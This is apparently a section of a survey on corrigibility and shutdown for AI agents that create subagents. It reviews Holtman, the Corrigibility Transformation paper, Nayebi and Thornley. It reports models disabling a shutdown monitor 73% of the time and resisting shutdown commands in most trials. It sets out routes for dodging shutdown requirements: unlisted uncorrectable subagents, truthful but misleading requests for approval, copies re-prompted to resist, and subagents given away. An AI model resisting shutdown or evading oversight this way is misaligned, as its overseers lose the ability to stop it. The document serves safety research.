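### A car factory with a second assembly line

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tests a repair in a simulated car factory run by an agent that can predict everything that will happen. On each turn the agent builds ten cars, earning 2 for each petrol car or 1 for each electric car. The public eventually decides that petrol car production should stop and presses a button, after which the agent loses 2 for each new petrol car. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of turn 6, but the agent can build one fewer car and use the effort to lobby them to press it earlier or later.

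An agent lobbies for delay if it gets no compensation. With full compensation, it doesn't lobby and builds petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards.

Holtman then lets the agent interrupt production to build a second assembly line, which makes only petrol cars and has a subagent in charge. The agent can choose a subagent that stops when it receives a signal or one that never stops, and both cost the same. If the second line is still running after the press, its ten petrol cars cost the agent 20 a turn. Holtman compares four designs:

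| Design of the main agent | Subagent it builds | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Stoppable | Yes |
| Full compensation | Either | No |
| Full compensation and a readiness penalty | Stoppable | No |
| 90% compensation | Stoppable | A little |

The agent without compensation expects to lose the 20 itself, so it wants a line it can stop. It sends the stop signal one turn before the press because the signal takes a turn to arrive. The fully compensated agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button, so it values the two subagents equally. If the stoppable one had cost slightly more, the agent would presumably have built the other one, as in the construction example.

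The readiness penalty breaks the tie by taking 10,000 from the agent on any turn when its prospects after a press would be worth less than 5. With an unstoppable line, the agent would lose 20 a turn after the press and could earn back at most 10 from electric cars, so its prospects would be negative. It therefore builds the stoppable line. It still waits for the press before sending the signal, so the second line makes one last batch of petrol cars and the agent loses 20 once.

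Giving only 90% of the compensation also works, because the agent then cares slightly about what happens after the press. But it also gives the agent a slight reason to influence the press, and in the simulation the agent lobbies for delay on two turns.

Holtman's readiness penalty doesn't require a definition of a subagent. Like an influence limit, it is based on results, and it shares the weakness of covering only the results that someone thought to include. Holtman gives the example of a subagent that makes petrol engines. The shutdown goal counts finished cars, so an engine line that never stops doesn't lower the agent's score, and none of the four designs gives the agent an incentive to make that line stoppable.

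Holtman suggests several remedies. Society could ensure that components with a built-in stop function are always the cheapest to buy. Designers could add a penalty for every unstoppable subagent, but they would then have to define both "stopped" and "sub-agent originally created by the agent". Holtman relies mainly on a third idea, that an advanced agent will usually have an incentive to keep control of its subagents because its own plans may change. The argument that the design meets the condition on subagents depends on this incentive being strong enough.

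That assumption is plausible for an agent that often revises its plans. But the compensated agent ignores the chance of a press when it plans, so that chance gives it no reason to keep control. It will build in a stop function only if it expects to need one for its ordinary goal.

### Letting the agent refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts by giving the agent a free way to refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown. This sounds like the opposite of what designers want, but an agent that can refuse for nothing has no reason to spend effort on disabling the button. The designers then replace the agent's goal with one that scores each action as follows:

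score = value of the action under the original goal if the agent refuses updates + δ if it accepts them

Here δ is any positive bonus for accepting updates. Suppose an agent can walk straight to its target, past a point where people may shut it down, or first take a detour to disable the shutdown signal. If it refuses all updates, the direct route is worth 10 and the detour 9. With δ = 1, accepting raises these scores to 11 and 10, so the agent goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown on the way. It receives the score when it chooses an action and cares only about the score for that choice, so it has no reason to protect its future.

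To cover subagents, the designers also let the agent, A, refuse updates on behalf of every agent descended from it. Suppose that, under the original goal, a subagent that nobody can correct is worth 10, while one that accepts correction is worth only 5 because people will probably stop it halfway. The new goal values both as though A would refuse every update to them, so both are worth 10 and A loses nothing by making the subagent correctable. The designers then subtract a penalty for creating an uncorrectable subagent. This penalty is larger than the gap in value between A's best and worst actions, so A chooses the correctable subagent.

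The theorem states that an agent with the resulting goal accepts updates and creates only agents that do the same, as do all their descendants. It loses no performance before the first request for an update. This result is exact, with no error term, but it has three assumptions:

- The original goal places no value on the agent keeping that goal.
- The rest of the world responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it has.
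- The designers know the full set of actions that create uncorrectable agents.

The last assumption is the most difficult. *Corrigibility Transformation* leaves a full definition of such actions for later work and suggests that, for now, designers could use the set of actions that train a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. That set excludes making a subagent by writing ordinary code or hiring somebody. The penalty in effect bans a list of actions, and A can look for one that isn't on the list.

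The transformation removes whatever A would have gained from a subagent's refusal to stop, so A has less reason to look for an unlisted uncorrectable subagent than it would under a plain ban. This partly answers the objection Soares and colleagues raised to penalties. But an uncorrectable subagent might also be quicker to build. If it is worth 10 and the correctable one 9, A still gains from finding an unlisted version. The theorem's performance claim leaves out this difference because it measures performance by the original goal minus the penalty.

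The experiments in *Corrigibility Transformation* concern updates to the agent itself, and none let an agent create another. In one experiment, three language models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected the cheating. When told in the prompt that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%.

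### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi gives a numerical guarantee for agents that create others. The setting is a game in which, on each turn, an assistant can act on its own, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. The assistant has five objectives, in order of importance:

1. Wait for approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Have little impact, according to a form of AUP that uses the assistant's beliefs about the state of the world.
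5. Do the task.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these, and the weights have to be far enough apart that less important objectives can't outweigh more important ones. For example, suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact penalty above zero is 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting earns +34 and acting alone earns −34, a difference of 68. The assistant could gain at most 44 on truthfulness, 21 on impact and 2 on the task by acting alone. That totals only 67, so it waits.

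For a single turn, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, never lies and incurs no impact penalty. Subagents appear only in the multi-turn version, where a "spawn" command starts a new agent from given code, weights or a prompt. Because this command passes on all five objectives by definition, the theorem doesn't show that an assistant would choose to pass them on.

The guarantee limits the chance that, at some point in T turns, the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or incurs an impact penalty:

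P(failure) ≤ ε × C × K

The first factor, ε, measures error. If the assistant's plans fall short of the best possible by up to ε₁, and its learned objectives are wrong by up to ε₂ on any turn, then ε = ε₁ + 4ε₂/(1 − γ). The last factor is K = 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹, which grows with the number of turns.

C is the sum of 1/(Δ − ε₀) over three safety margins, Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, where ε₀ is the most that later turns could matter. The margins measure how far the weights favour waiting over acting alone, truth over lies, and low impact over high impact on a single turn. Each margin must be larger than ε₀. If both errors are zero, the chance of failure is zero.

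Few realistic agents could meet the condition on the margins. Nayebi states in the appendix that adjusting the weights is enough only if γ is below 1/3 at best. The actual limit seems to be about 0.1, because the margin for low impact is smaller than that objective's weight, while ε₀ grows with the sum of all five weights. Three of the other weights also have to be larger than the one for low impact. At γ = 0.1, a reward on the next turn is worth a tenth of a reward now, whereas Turner and colleagues used γ = 0.996 in their gridworlds.

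For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards to a fixed range. But clipping every turn's reward also limits how large a margin can be, so clipping alone can't satisfy the condition once γ reaches 1/2.

A low γ also makes K very large. At γ = 0.05, K is 421 after three turns and 168,421 after five, so the guarantee is useful only if the errors are tiny.

A separate bound covers gradual loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the assistant avoids all the failures above, the chance that this measure ever exceeds λ over T turns is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.9 and T = 100, that upper limit is 99.6%.

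The formula for failure also doesn't change with the number of subagents. But if an assistant starts 100 subagents and each independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. Nayebi states in the 2026 version of the paper that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models.

### A subagent built without the spawn command

The theorem doesn't apply if A assembles SA from spare parts. In that case, the stepwise baseline in the 2026 version lets A avoid the low-impact penalty by doing nothing once SA is running. A may also avoid the penalty while building SA, if SA does nothing on its first turn and SA's existence doesn't affect any of the auxiliary functions.

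The off-switch objective doesn't help much either. Nayebi counts a shutdown as successful when the assistant is off, while the rest of the world carries on as before. SA is part of the rest of the world, so the shutdown still counts as successful if SA continues the task after A stops. The auxiliary function for changed objectives covers only A's objectives, not SA's.

Waiting for approval gives the best protection, because A can't build SA unless a person agrees to each step. This works if the person understands what the steps will produce together. A must describe the steps truthfully, but it could truthfully ask to connect a motor to a circuit board without revealing that the result will be an agent. Nayebi relies on the low-impact objective to prevent true but misleading statements, so the protection again depends on the penalty that SA was designed to avoid.

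The person could ask to test SA first, but Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if a certain computer program eventually finishes. A test that worked on every such agent could also be used to determine whether any given program will finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

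A test can cover a fixed number of turns, but SA could wait until it is over. People don't have to approve every kind of agent, though, and could still insist on designs simple enough to check.

### Copies and altered copies

The philosopher Elliott Thornley is optimistic for a more practical reason. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes his version of the problem, which is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. This version has no separate condition on subagents. Thornley's solution is an agent that compares only courses of events of the same length, so it won't sacrifice anything to make its own run longer.

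Thornley concedes that it is hard to make such agents always prefer subagents that people can shut down. But the easiest way for an agent A to make a subagent is to copy itself, and an exact copy would have the same attitude to shutdown. To get an equally capable subagent that resists shutdown, A would have to alter the copy, probably by training it. A would then face its own alignment problem, because the altered copy might not do what A wanted. Thornley adds that A wouldn't give up anything to hide the attempt, so people would probably notice it, and that developers could train A specifically not to produce altered copies.

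This argument is strongest for AIs whose behaviour depends mainly on their training. The behaviour of current language models also depends on their instructions, and A can change a copy's instructions without training it. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of thirteen models kept working past a shutdown command in 88% to 95% of trials. Adding an instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. If a line of text can make a model accept shutdown, A might be able to write one that makes a copy resist it. Thornley's agents would need an attitude to shutdown that stays the same whatever A writes in a copy's prompt.

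A copy also inherits A's faults, but not its connection to the off switch. Even if a copy on another server would stop when someone pressed its off switch, people would still need a switch that reaches that server.

### What counts as creating an agent

If subagents inherit the restriction, the designers don't have to choose a baseline, list facts about the world or find a safe value of μ, as they would with an influence limit. If people discover that the restriction on A was faulty, they can correct the subagents too. But inheritance doesn't limit a correctable subagent's influence before somebody corrects it. *Corrigibility Transformation* acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can request an update, and recommends further work on cautious behaviour, citing AUP as an example.

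The designers also have to define what it means for a subagent to stop. Soares and colleagues ask whether an AI that has started constructing a building should abandon its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or take down what it has built, which would require parts of the AI to stay active for hours or days.

Above all, the designers need to know when A has created an agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* assumes a list of the relevant actions, Nayebi assumes a special command, and Thornley's argument applies to copies. These approaches cover the obvious cases, but not the companies, scattered programs and people persuaded by A that made a ban on creating subagents hard to write.

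The requirement is especially hard to apply to people because they can't inherit a shutdown button. Holtman imagines that the agent pays for a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. After someone presses the agent's shutdown button, it can stop paying, but it is unclear whether it may disband the club or must stop the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman suggests using something like property rights, so that the agent has to stop only what it owns. That would protect the club, but A could avoid the requirement by giving its subagents away.

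A mistake in the definition of a subagent may still do less harm under this requirement than under a ban. A ban deprives A of all help from subagents, so A gains a lot by finding something the definition misses. If A can have correctable subagents that work just as well, one the definition misses gives it little extra. A's reason to look for one then depends on how much slower or weaker a subagent becomes when it has to accept correction.
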